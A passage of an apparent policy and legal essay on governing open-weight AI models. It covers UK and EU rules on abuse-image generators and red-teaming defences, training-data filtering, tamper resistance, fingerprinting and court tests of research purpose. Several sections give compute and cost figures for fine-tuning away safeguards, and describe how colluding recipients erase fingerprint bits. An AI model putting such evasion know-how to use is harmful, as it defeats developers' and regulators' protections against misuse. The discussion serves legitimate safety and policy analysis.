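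A safety researcher might try the crime-prevention defence, which depends on the researcher's purpose, but would have to prove it in court after being charged. The defence also covers only this offence, while the images that a test produces fall under older offences with their own defences. Parliament seems to have left out a broader defence deliberately, since the same Act gives a "legitimate reason" defence to people in Scotland who possess written guidance on creating such images but provides no such defence for people who possess a model.

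Websites that host other people's files are not liable for a model a user uploads if they didn't know what the model was and remove it promptly when they find out. A site such as Hugging Face therefore doesn't have to work out why anyone wants the file.

### Who can be authorised

The bill originally included a power to authorise tests only to investigate image generators made for child abuse. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a replacement that also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained the change to the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The replacement became section 111 of the Act.

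Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The defence can cover the older image offences as well as the new one, so it can protect an authorised tester who possesses an illegal model or who generates illegal images with an ordinary model.

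The Act doesn't limit who can apply. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and mentions a group of experts to design safeguards. The Act also leaves the conditions to regulations, which can set them or let the Secretary of State decide them case by case. The regulations can also allow the government to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover its costs, and fine testers who break the conditions. Hanson promised strict conditions and oversight in the House of Lords on 27 November (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

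The power to make these regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but the defence won't exist until the government makes them. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft, according to the *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). As of early December 2026, the government doesn't seem to have made any regulations or brought the image-generator offence into force. The official online text still marked that offence as pending in late August. So nobody can yet hold an authorisation under section 111, and a tester who produces an illegal image still risks prosecution under the older offences.

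### The EU's new prohibitions

The EU has dealt with the same problem mainly through product rules. The Digital Omnibus added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text. The first ban prohibits AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second prohibits systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, "except where a 'without right' defense applies under national law". Both bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

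A further paragraph limits the bans, with separate tests for providers and for deployers, the Act's word for people and organisations that use a system other than privately:

| Who | When the ban applies | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system intended for such material | Always | Purpose |
| Provider of any other system | If generating the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards | Capability and missing safeguards |
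| Deployer | If it uses the system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material" | Purpose |

The test for ordinary systems is the most useful for regulators, because they can run the system and examine its safeguards without asking why the provider built it. According to the Omnibus's preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union, the safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the generation of such material. They must also allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification".

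If fine-tuning an open-weight model counts as a significant modification, the developer doesn't have to ensure that the model's safeguards survive it. If a few hours of fine-tuning on a home computer isn't significant, hardly any open image generator would pass. Under the preamble, providers are also expected to correct reported problems, but only as far as is reasonable given how they released the system, and it gives open-source releases as an example. This limit is realistic, but it makes the duty weakest for open-source releases, where nobody else can correct the problems.

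The bans apply to AI systems and don't mention models, so posting only a file of weights probably doesn't break them, though turning the weights into an app could. The European Commission may clarify this in its guidelines, but Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that these are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies that break the bans face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, though for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two.

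### Research on a prohibited system

Article 2(6) still excludes research-only systems from the whole AI Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms, so the new bans don't apply to them. A laboratory that built its own system purely to study how to detect abuse images could probably rely on this exclusion.

Article 2(6) doesn't cover most safety testing, because the tester examines a system that somebody else built for ordinary customers. A developer testing its own product before release has a better claim under the separate exemption for pre-release testing. But neither exemption protects anyone from criminal law. According to the Omnibus's preamble, conduct covered by the bans may also be a crime, and the bans don't prevent a prosecution.

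The "without right" exception is more helpful. The phrase comes from a 2011 EU directive that requires member states to punish offences involving child abuse material when they are committed without right, so states can permit some conduct, such as police investigations. The Omnibus's preamble adds "red-teaming and evaluation activities", meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, when the aim is to check whether it complies with the ban.

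This protection still depends on the purpose of the testing and on each country's law. A preamble can't create a defence that a country's criminal code lacks, so the same testing might be lawful in one member state and a crime in another.

The ban on intimate images of adults has no such exception, but testers need one less because they can use pictures of adult volunteers who have explicitly consented, which takes the test outside the ban. The UK has a similar offence, in force since 29 June 2026, of making or supplying tools that create fake intimate images. Developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used on people without their consent, and tests with volunteers could help them show this. Nobody can volunteer a child for such a test, so a developer may have to show that its safeguards work against child abuse images when the most direct test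 is a crime.

### Why a permission is easier to check

If police searched a university's computer and found a model made for generating abuse images, under a research exemption they would have to examine research plans, emails and publications to decide whether the researchers were genuine. An offender who worked at the university could produce much of the same evidence. Under the UK's scheme, police would first ask whether the Secretary of State had authorised the university, and the government could answer from its own records.

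Purpose still matters, but officials can consider it when someone applies, before the applicant has done anything illegal. They can ask for more information, limit the work to named staff or refuse. A court judging purpose after the event has only whatever evidence exists, and the accused has a strong incentive to present their purpose favourably.

The permission also covers only the tester, not anyone who receives a copy of the model. If an authorised tester gave a copy to a friend, the friend would commit an offence by knowingly keeping it, even without having accepted any licence. An authorised tester couldn't publish the weights for other researchers to study, because the people who downloaded them would have no permission.

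An authorised tester can still misuse its access. The police would need to check that it kept to its conditions, perhaps by comparing its records with the tests it had agreed to run. They would also have to find unauthorised copies on private computers, which a list of authorised testers wouldn't help them do.

The approach suits these models because almost nobody has a good reason to possess one. A general language model, however, has millions of legitimate users, and requiring each of them to get permission would end the open release of weights.

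### Delay, few testers and uncovered research

More than a year has passed since the government announced the testing defence, and no tester can use it yet. The regulations need parliamentary approval, and also consultation because parts of them may fall within the powers of the Scottish and Northern Irish governments. Once the scheme starts, applications will take time too. The Act sets no deadline for deciding them and doesn't guarantee an appeal to anyone the government refuses. A delay of a few months matters little for a hosted model that its developer can repair later, but much more for open weights, because the developer has to test them before publishing.

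The number of authorised testers will probably be small. As a hypothetical example, if the government authorised ten organisations and each tested one model every working day, or 250 a year, together they would need four years to test 10,000 models. Hugging Face had about 40,000 RAIL-licensed repositories in early 2024, many of them for image generators. The testers would have to concentrate on popular models, and offenders could still use obscure ones.

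Section 111 permits testing but doesn't require developers to test their models or let anyone else test them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

Ordinary academics may lose the most. A doctoral student can lawfully download an open-weight image generator and study its biases or its treatment of artists' styles. But if the student checks whether it generates child abuse images and it does, the student has created illegal material. Casper and colleagues recommend testing open models by fine-tuning them for harm. Once the new offence is in force, doing that here without permission would probably count as adapting a model to create such images. The student could apply for an authorisation, but a small research group may not be able to manage the fee and the security conditions. Even with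 an authorisation, the defence covers testing technology and activities connected with testing, and it's unclear whether that would include using the results to develop a better safeguard.

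## Filtering, tamper resistance and fingerprints in released weights

The UK's testing scheme relies on officials to decide who may hold a model. Developers can also change the weights before anyone receives them. These changes can only limit what every user can do, including honest researchers, or help trace where a copy came from. They can't detect why somebody is using a model. But because the changes are in the weights, users can't simply switch them off, whereas they could switch off the log that came with VibeVoice.

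### Leaving hazardous material out of training

A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The Arc Institute, a US research organisation, and its partners did this for Evo 2, a model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

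Evo 2's developers then checked that excluding the viruses had worked. The model was poor at predicting the DNA of those viruses, and its scores for mutations in human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements. The developers published the weights, code and training data under an open-source licence, so nobody has to apply for access, as they do for AlphaFold 3.

The main experiment on filtering a language model's training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on unfiltered text, and others on text from which material related to biological threats had been removed.

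The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 8% of the documents in the main training phase contained at least two of the terms. A small classifier, a model trained to sort documents into categories, could then screen those documents so that the harmless ones were kept. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged. A milder version used the classifier in the final training phase, which cut the share removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

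O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The standard questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model judged each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

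When the researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, where a step is one small update to the weights, on about 305 million tokens of relevant text. The best safeguards added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the other safeguards. Honest users could therefore remove those safeguards by accident, for example when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

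The filtered models could use an answer contained in a passage supplied with the question, so a model connected to a search engine would be able to answer more questions than the tests suggest. Adding other safeguards helped, but no combination withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work better for specialised facts than for general behaviour, since a model can write abuse without rare knowledge. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots.

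### The cost of restoring what a filter removed

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the greater obstacle is getting good training data. Experts spent over $200,000 writing the test questions and collecting the related documents, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble.

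Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the training runs in *Deep Ignorance* took nearly 10 hours on a single advanced chip, which would cost about $50 at $5 an hour. This assumes that someone already has suitable data.

In their own experiment, the researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models. Before any further training, the filter worked well. When the models' size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing for this cost less than $80 even for the largest model.

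That figure leaves out the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant protein data is already public. A filter is therefore a much weaker safeguard for a biological model such as Evo 2 than for a language model whose missing material is hard to collect. Maiwald and colleagues cite earlier work in which further training improved some of Evo 2's restricted abilities. Nobody knows how much of the ability lost to filtering this training restored, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

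The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The experiment also measured how well the models handled viral proteins, but did not test whether they could help someone cause harm.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes rearranging the weights of the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* without changing its outputs. In the runs tested, this made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one. The filtered model's resistance may therefore depend partly on how its weights are arranged, and not only on what it never read. The result covers particular runs with a limited training budget, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless. But a regulator shouldn't treat proof that a developer removed certain data as proof that the model is hard to retrain.

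Developers also have difficulty proving that they removed data. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove that it excluded certain data without revealing the rest, but Casper and colleagues say these methods currently require too much computing to be practical for large models. They also note that developers' documents often omit how much data a filter removed. An inspector can test what the finished model knows, but a poor score might only mean that the inspector asked the wrong questions.

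### Stronger filters and separate versions

Two other groups have tried to make filtering more precise or longer-lasting, using medical knowledge in their experiments as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of the whole documents that earlier filters removed. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its knowledge of biology fell only slightly.

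In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from the subject. Their model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model that was only filtered needed 0.10 million, so the extra training made the model about 20 times as resistant. In a model about one-ninth the size, the extra training made only a threefold difference.

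The absolute cost was still tiny. By the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the further training took

6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 operations

At the chip speed that Maiwald and colleagues assume, one chip could do this in about 40 seconds. The model still did worse on medical questions than the one that had only been through the filter, so it had not recovered everything. But a safety report that said "20 times more resistant" would be misleading if it didn't also give the compute required.

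Both experiments also show that filtering removes knowledge legitimate users need. A model without medical knowledge is of little use to a doctor, and one without virology is of little use to many of the scientists a research exemption is meant to help.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution. They train one model with several small removable modules and direct most of what it learns about a sensitive subject into that subject's module. In one test, an 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module took away most of the corresponding ability and left the model's other abilities nearly intact. The results closely matched those of five separate models trained on filtered data, and training took about a fifth of the computing.

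A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted researchers. It would have to delete the module from the public file, because users could turn a disabled module back on. Deletion withstood further training on about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect that more training would partly restore the lost capability.

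If a developer released a filtered version of a model to the public and reserved the complete version for researchers, the two groups would no longer hold the same file. An inspector who found the complete version on somebody's computer could infer that it came, directly or indirectly, from someone with special access. But if the developer had given researchers the weights, one of them could leak the complete version, as somebody leaked LLaMA. The developer would avoid this problem by hosting the complete version, so that researchers could use it without receiving the weights.

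### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can also train a finished model to resist later changes to its safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, TAR, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A few steps had been enough to remove earlier safeguards.

TAR did less well in outside tests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two evaluations in which it did not resist fine-tuning well and made the model less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. They left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because it was expensive and delicate to run.

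TAR's record is fairly typical. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, report that inventors of such methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. In tests by other people, the best methods withstood only several hundred training steps. These figures are closer than they look because a step usually uses several examples. At the 16 examples per step that O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples. But outsiders also try attacks that the inventors didn't prepare for, and a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another.

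The number of fine-tuning steps is a poor legal standard because the cost of a step depends on the size of the model and the number of examples. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A rule that treated tamper-resistant models leniently would work better if it were based on how much money, data and skill an outsider would need to undo the protection, as measured by someone other than the developer.

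Few developers publish information about how well their models resist tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documents for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what its model could do after hostile fine-tuning. Some developers may have done this work without describing it.

### One mark for a model or one for each recipient

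Fingerprints are detectable features that help identify a copy of a model. They don't limit what the model can do. A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern to the weights. The developer can ask the question even when somebody else is hosting the model, but needs the weights file to check for the pattern. Another technique marks the text a model produces, but it often depends on separate software that users can disable.

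If every copy has the same fingerprint, the developer can use it to show where a model came from. Suppose a company sells a chatbot and denies building it on a model with a research-only licence. The developer could send the chatbot the secret question, and the expected answer would be strong evidence that the company was lying, though it wouldn't show how the company got the weights.

To find out which recipient a copy of the weights came from, the developer needs to mark each recipient's copy differently. Google does this with AlphaFold 3's weights, but Meta apparently did not do it with LLaMA's.

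A mark can be a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible marks. To give each of 10,000 recipients a different mark, the developer needs at least 14 bits, because 13 bits allow only 2^13 = 8,192 marks, while 14 allow 2^14 = 16,384.

In practice, 14 bits would be too few because the recipients would be using 10,000 of the 16,384 possible marks, or 61%. If later fine-tuning changed a single bit, the altered mark would have about a 61% chance of belonging to another recipient, and the developer would accuse an innocent person. Longer marks leave most combinations unused, so a damaged mark is more likely to match nobody. The developer can also repeat each bit in several places.

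Recipients who compare their copies cause a bigger problem. Suppose two of them find every bit on which their marks differ and erase it before leaking the file. If the developer assigned the bits at random, their marks agree on about half of them. An innocent recipient remains a suspect on any given bit if the pair erased it (a chance of 1/2) or if it survived and happens to match (1/2 × 1/2). That makes 3/4 for each bit, so the expected number of innocent suspects with a mark of k bits is about

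10,000 × (3/4)^k

Suppose a developer gives 10,000 people copies of a model, each marked with a random string of bits, and two of them compare copies and erase the bits that differ. With 14-bit marks, about 178 innocent recipients would be expected to match the remaining bits by chance. The developer would need 49 bits to bring that number below 0.01, or 436 bits if five recipients compared copies. Real marks may need to be longer still, because the recipients could change the differing bits to plausible values instead of erasing them, and the developer wouldn't know which ones to ignore.

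A model with billions of parameters has ample room for hundreds of identifying bits. The difficulty is making the marks survive ordinary changes to the model without affecting its performance. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which marks meant to identify a model's output became undetectable after someone fine-tuned the model or stored its weights less precisely to save memory. Some marks in the weights have been much harder to remove, but they can still fail after a combination of changes, or when someone trains a new model on the marked model's answers. There is no standard test of how long marks last under realistic combinations of changes, so a developer would have trouble telling a court how often its method identifies the wrong person.

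### Tracing a leak

Recipient marks suit a gated release, because the developer knows who received each copy and has forbidden them to share it. The marks may also discourage leaks. In the LLaMA example, the chance of at least one leak among 4,000 recipients was 98%. If fear of being traced cut each person's chance of leaking from one in a thousand to one in 10,000 (another invented figure), the overall chance would fall to 33%. That is much lower, but still too high if a single leak could be disastrous.

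Fingerprints would achieve almost nothing for a public download. A website could give every visitor a slightly different file, and 22 bits would be enough to distinguish the 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b. But the developer could link each fingerprint only to an account name or an internet address, and most open licences allow people to pass the file on. Different files would also make it harder to check that a download is genuine, which people often do by comparing it with a published checksum, a short code calculated from the file.

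Even a perfect trace identifies only the copy's first recipient, which may be a whole institution, as with Harvard's copy of AlphaFold 3. The recipient may also be innocent if someone stole the weights from a badly protected server.

The mark provides even less information about people who later download the leaked copy. They all get the same mark, so it doesn't help show which of them are doing research.

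### Ancestry and missing licences

Researchers can sometimes find out where a model came from even if nobody marked it. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative model resembles its parent. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. Such evidence could help a developer enforce a licence against someone who has renamed its model.

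Testing one pair of models takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models arrive on some days. The methods have trouble with models made by averaging the weights of several others, and with models trained on another model's answers, because their weights need not resemble the original's. They also have trouble when people deliberately hide a model's origin, and those are the people a developer would most want to catch.

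The small files that accompany a model's weights can also be used to fill gaps in its history. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) covers 317,133 language models on Hugging Face. More than half of the entries for licence and for method of modification were blank. The researchers trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file, which describes the model's structure. Their "semantic fingerprint" is not a hidden mark and doesn't involve the weights.

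Filling in the blanks more than doubled the number of licence chains traceable from parent to derivative, from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with incompatible terms rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict was a derivative licensed for commercial use when its parent allowed only non-commercial use. A research-only condition can therefore disappear from the label within one generation, much as licence texts and copyright notices did in the audit by Jewitt and colleagues.

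The larger number of chains is weak evidence of accuracy, because the program always makes a prediction, whether or not it is right. It predicted the model type correctly for 97.7% of models, but a licence is harder to infer from a model's structure. Two developers can publish models with the same structure under different licences, and anyone can edit a configuration file. A predicted licence is useful for deciding which models a lawyer should check first, but it can't give a downstream user permission that the original developer never granted.

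## How courts and regulators decide what a release was for

Anyone applying a purpose-based exemption needs evidence from outside the model file, because a filter or a fingerprint can't show why a developer released the model. Judges and officials already decide similar questions. German courts have ruled on whether a non-profit built a free dataset for research. The European Commission has drafted guidance on how to tell what an AI system is for, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long dealt with diagnostic products that carry a "research use only" label.

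### One photograph among 5.85 billion

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that publishes free datasets for AI research. Its dataset LAION-5B contains links to 5.85 billion images, each with a description, but not the images themselves. Both companies and academics have used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

LAION started from an American dataset of image addresses and captions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images, used software to compare each one with its caption, and dropped the pairs that didn't match well enough. One of the images was a watermarked preview of a picture by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, which a picture agency had posted on its website. The agency's terms prohibited access by bots and other automated programs. Kneschke sued for an injunction, arguing that LAION had made an unauthorised copy.

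The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024, and the city's Higher Regional Court dismissed an appeal on 10 December 2025. Both courts agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, so the dispute was about whether a copyright exception excused the copying.

### The two exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining means analysing digital works automatically to obtain information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. This requires copying the works, so a 2019 EU directive created two copyright exceptions, which Germany adopted as sections 44b and 60d of its Copyright Act.

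Section 44b allows anyone, including companies, to copy works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved the right to mine them. For works online, that reservation must be machine-readable.

Section 60d covers mining for scientific research by universities, research institutes and similar organisations. They qualify if they pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all their profits in research or work under a state-recognised public mandate. Rights holders can't opt out of this mining, as heise online's *AI Training* explains, and they aren't paid for it.

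A research purpose therefore matters most when a rights holder has validly opted out, and the two Hamburg courts disagreed about whether the agency had. The Regional Court thought the agency's terms, written in ordinary sentences, were probably machine-readable because AI can read such text, but it didn't decide the point and relied on the research exception alone. The Higher Regional Court held that Kneschke had not shown that software could read such terms in 2021, so LAION could rely on both exceptions. It observed that a program able to match pictures with captions can't necessarily evaluate long terms of use.

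The law firm Bird & Bird's commentary *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* points out that the appeal ruling depended heavily on the technology of 2021. Language models can now read terms of use easily. Anyone who repeated LAION's work today might well face a valid opt-out and would then have to prove a research purpose.

### What counted as research

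Kneschke argued that LAION didn't do research. He said that its statutes referred to promoting research rather than doing it, and that it was unclear what was scientific about a list of links.

The Regional Court defined scientific research as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. The definition covered preparatory steps and did not require the research to succeed. Building a dataset might not produce knowledge by itself, but other people could use the dataset to gain some. The court accepted LAION's publication of the dataset free of charge, which made it available to AI researchers, as evidence that the dataset was meant for that purpose. It therefore didn't need to decide whether LAION also developed its own models.

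The Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) reached the same result by looking more closely at the work. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), describes creating the dataset as a methodical, verifiable process aimed at gaining knowledge later, and classes it as applied research. Bird & Bird add that the judges considered LAION's new filtering methods, which used a model called CLIP to score how well a picture fits a text.

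The appeal court's evidence is better. Almost any free upload makes something available to researchers, including one a company posts for publicity. Documenting a method so that other people can check it takes real work, and a developer with no interest in research has less reason to do it.

### Why commercial use by others did not matter

Both courts knew that companies used LAION's dataset, and neither thought this ruled out the research exception. The Regional Court held that whether research is commercial depends on the activity itself, not on how the organisation is run or financed. LAION gave the dataset away, and nobody had shown that it was using the dataset to develop a product of its own. The Higher Regional Court reasoned that a free, open release is by nature available to everyone. *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), from the picture industry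 association CEPIC, reprints an announcement in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice summarised this reasoning.

The photographer also argued that AI-generated pictures would compete with human work. The Regional Court separated three stages: building a dataset, training a model on it and using the model to make pictures. When LAION built the dataset, nobody could foresee how well the training would go or what the model would produce. The judges concluded that a general intention to make AI-generated pictures possible was too uncertain to determine whether building the dataset was lawful.

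This helps anyone who publishes weights for research, because the courts did not substitute other people's purposes for the publisher's. But two features of the case made that easier.

The research exception covered only the downloads LAION made in 2021. A company that later uses LAION's list to train a commercial model has to download the pictures itself, and LAION's research purpose doesn't cover those downloads. The company needs its own legal basis, usually the general exception, which lets photographers opt out.

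A company that uses finished weights may not need to copy any of the works the model was trained on. Suppose a non-profit mines photographs under the research exception, trains an image generator and publishes the weights. A company could then sell pictures made with the model without downloading a single photograph. Photographers who had opted out of commercial mining would have no obvious claim against the company, unless a court found that the weights contain copies of their pictures. The Hamburg courts didn't have to address this, because LAION had published only a list of links.

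A dataset's eventual uses are also hard to foresee, whereas a developer can test a finished model before release. The developer would therefore have more trouble arguing that a harmful use was too uncertain to consider.

### Funding, employees and a $5,000 payment

An organisation can't use the research exception if it works with a private company that has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The Regional Court held that Kneschke had to prove that a company had both.

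Kneschke claimed that one company had financed the dataset and placed its employees in important positions at LAION. A LAION co-founder was the company's head of machine learning operations, and another LAION member was a research scientist there. The court ruled that these jobs didn't prove the company controlled LAION's research. Kneschke also hadn't claimed that the company got the dataset before anyone else.

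The photographer, Kneschke, submitted a 2021 chat that he said showed LAION's co-founder agreeing to give a company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court didn't decide whether this amounted to preferential access, because nobody had shown that the company controlled LAION.

The Higher Regional Court agreed. According to Bird & Bird, it held that supplying computing power or making a small payment doesn't give a company control over a research agenda. Some of LAION's members worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, but this would have mattered only if they had controlled LAION on their employers' behalf. Donations and outside funding didn't make the work commercial either.

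Each of these findings is reasonable. If a donated chip or a member's day job were enough to disqualify an organisation, few university laboratories would qualify. But the test is very hard for an outsider to use. Kneschke had job titles and a chat log, while LAION and its partners would have held any funding agreements, minutes and emails.

The law also requires both influence and preferential access. If a non-profit publishes its results to everyone at the same time, no company has preferential access, however much influence the company has. A company that doesn't mind sharing with its competitors could therefore pay a non-profit to build the dataset it wants. The requirement of a non-commercial purpose might exclude the worst cases, though the courts here accepted free publication as evidence of such a purpose too.

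### The appeal to the Federal Court

Summaries of the appeal ruling differ. The law firm Bird & Bird thinks it confirms that the mining exceptions cover the training of generative AI. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* reports that the court refused to interpret the exceptions in a way that excludes training, and treated the later use of the dataset for training as applied research too. The Federal Court's narrower summary explains that comparing a picture with its caption was already mining, so it didn't matter whether later training was as well. The narrower summary is safer to rely on because the claim concerned only the download of a photograph for the dataset.

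The Federal Court heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, stressed that the case was only about creating the dataset, according to *Datensatz für KI-Training*, an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining requires large amounts of data, whereas LAION's software compared one picture with one caption at a time. That argument looks weak, because section 44b expressly covers analysing a single work. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of mining.

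Koch also explained that the court would have to send any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A few days later, Preiss reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) that the German judges were poised to do so, and that the research exemption was among the issues. The judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they refer the case, LAION and Kneschke could wait a long time for a final answer.

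The EU court is already considering mining in another case, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, but he discussed them anyway. In his view, the general exception usually covers training if the developer has lawful access to the works. A developer therefore can't take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (KIberblick, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026).

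The opinion isn't binding, but the court often follows its advocates general. If it does here, companies will rarely need to claim a research purpose for training unless a rights holder has validly opted out.

### Intended purpose under the EU AI Act

The Hamburg courts looked mainly at what LAION had done. Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, regulators instead determine a system's intended purpose from what the provider says in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation, so they don't have to guess what the provider privately hoped for.

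This test determines whether many AI systems count as high-risk. For example, systems for ranking job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness do.

A provider could try to avoid the high-risk category by selling its product as an assistant for any office task and never mentioning hiring, while knowing that recruiters will buy it. Under paragraph 12 of the general principles in the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, regulators should assume that it intends the high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them.

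Suppose the company adds a clause to its terms of service forbidding customers to use the assistant for hiring. Its website still has a testimonial from a recruiter who uses the assistant to choose interview candidates, and its sales staff show the same example to new customers. Under the draft, the regulator would disregard the clause and rely on the marketing, because the exclusion isn't consistent. If the company removed the testimonial, retrained its sales staff and repeated the exclusion in its instructions, the exclusion should count, even if a few customers ignored it.

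If a company consistently leaves hiring out of its marketing, that is much better evidence that its model wasn't meant for hiring than a disclaimer alone. Any company can add a clause to a contract, but leaving hiring out of all its marketing may lose it sales to recruiters, so a company that wanted those sales would be less likely to do it. The evidence is weaker for a free research model, whose developer has no sales to lose.

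Providers may respond with long standard lists of exclusions, from which a regulator would soon learn very little. The draft also relies on what a provider communicates, so it is less clear what follows if a provider excludes ranking job applicants but can see from its own records that customers are doing it. Like the Commission's other guidelines, the draft isn't binding.

Article 3(12) and the high-risk rules concern AI systems, whereas a bare file of weights may be only a model. A university that posts weights and describes them as useful for any language task has probably not supplied a high-risk system. If it adds a public chat page, it is offering a system, and its description of that system starts to matter to whether the system is high-risk. Many repositories fall between these cases because they contain weights and a short program for trying them out.

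If a company builds a hiring tool with the university's weights, its own brochures and instructions determine the tool's intended purpose.

A regulator could judge a claim that a model is for research in the same way, by reading the developer's public statements together. A research disclaimer would carry little weight if the company's blog recommended the model to banks. The licence is harder to interpret as evidence. VibeVoice's MIT licence looks inconsistent with its research-only description, but an EU developer could reasonably combine the two to keep the Act's open-source exemption.

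### "Research use only" on diagnostic products

In the United States, a company may need the FDA's clearance or approval before it sells chemicals, test kits or instruments for diagnosing patients from blood and other samples. If the product is still in the laboratory research phase, the company can instead supply it with the label "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures."

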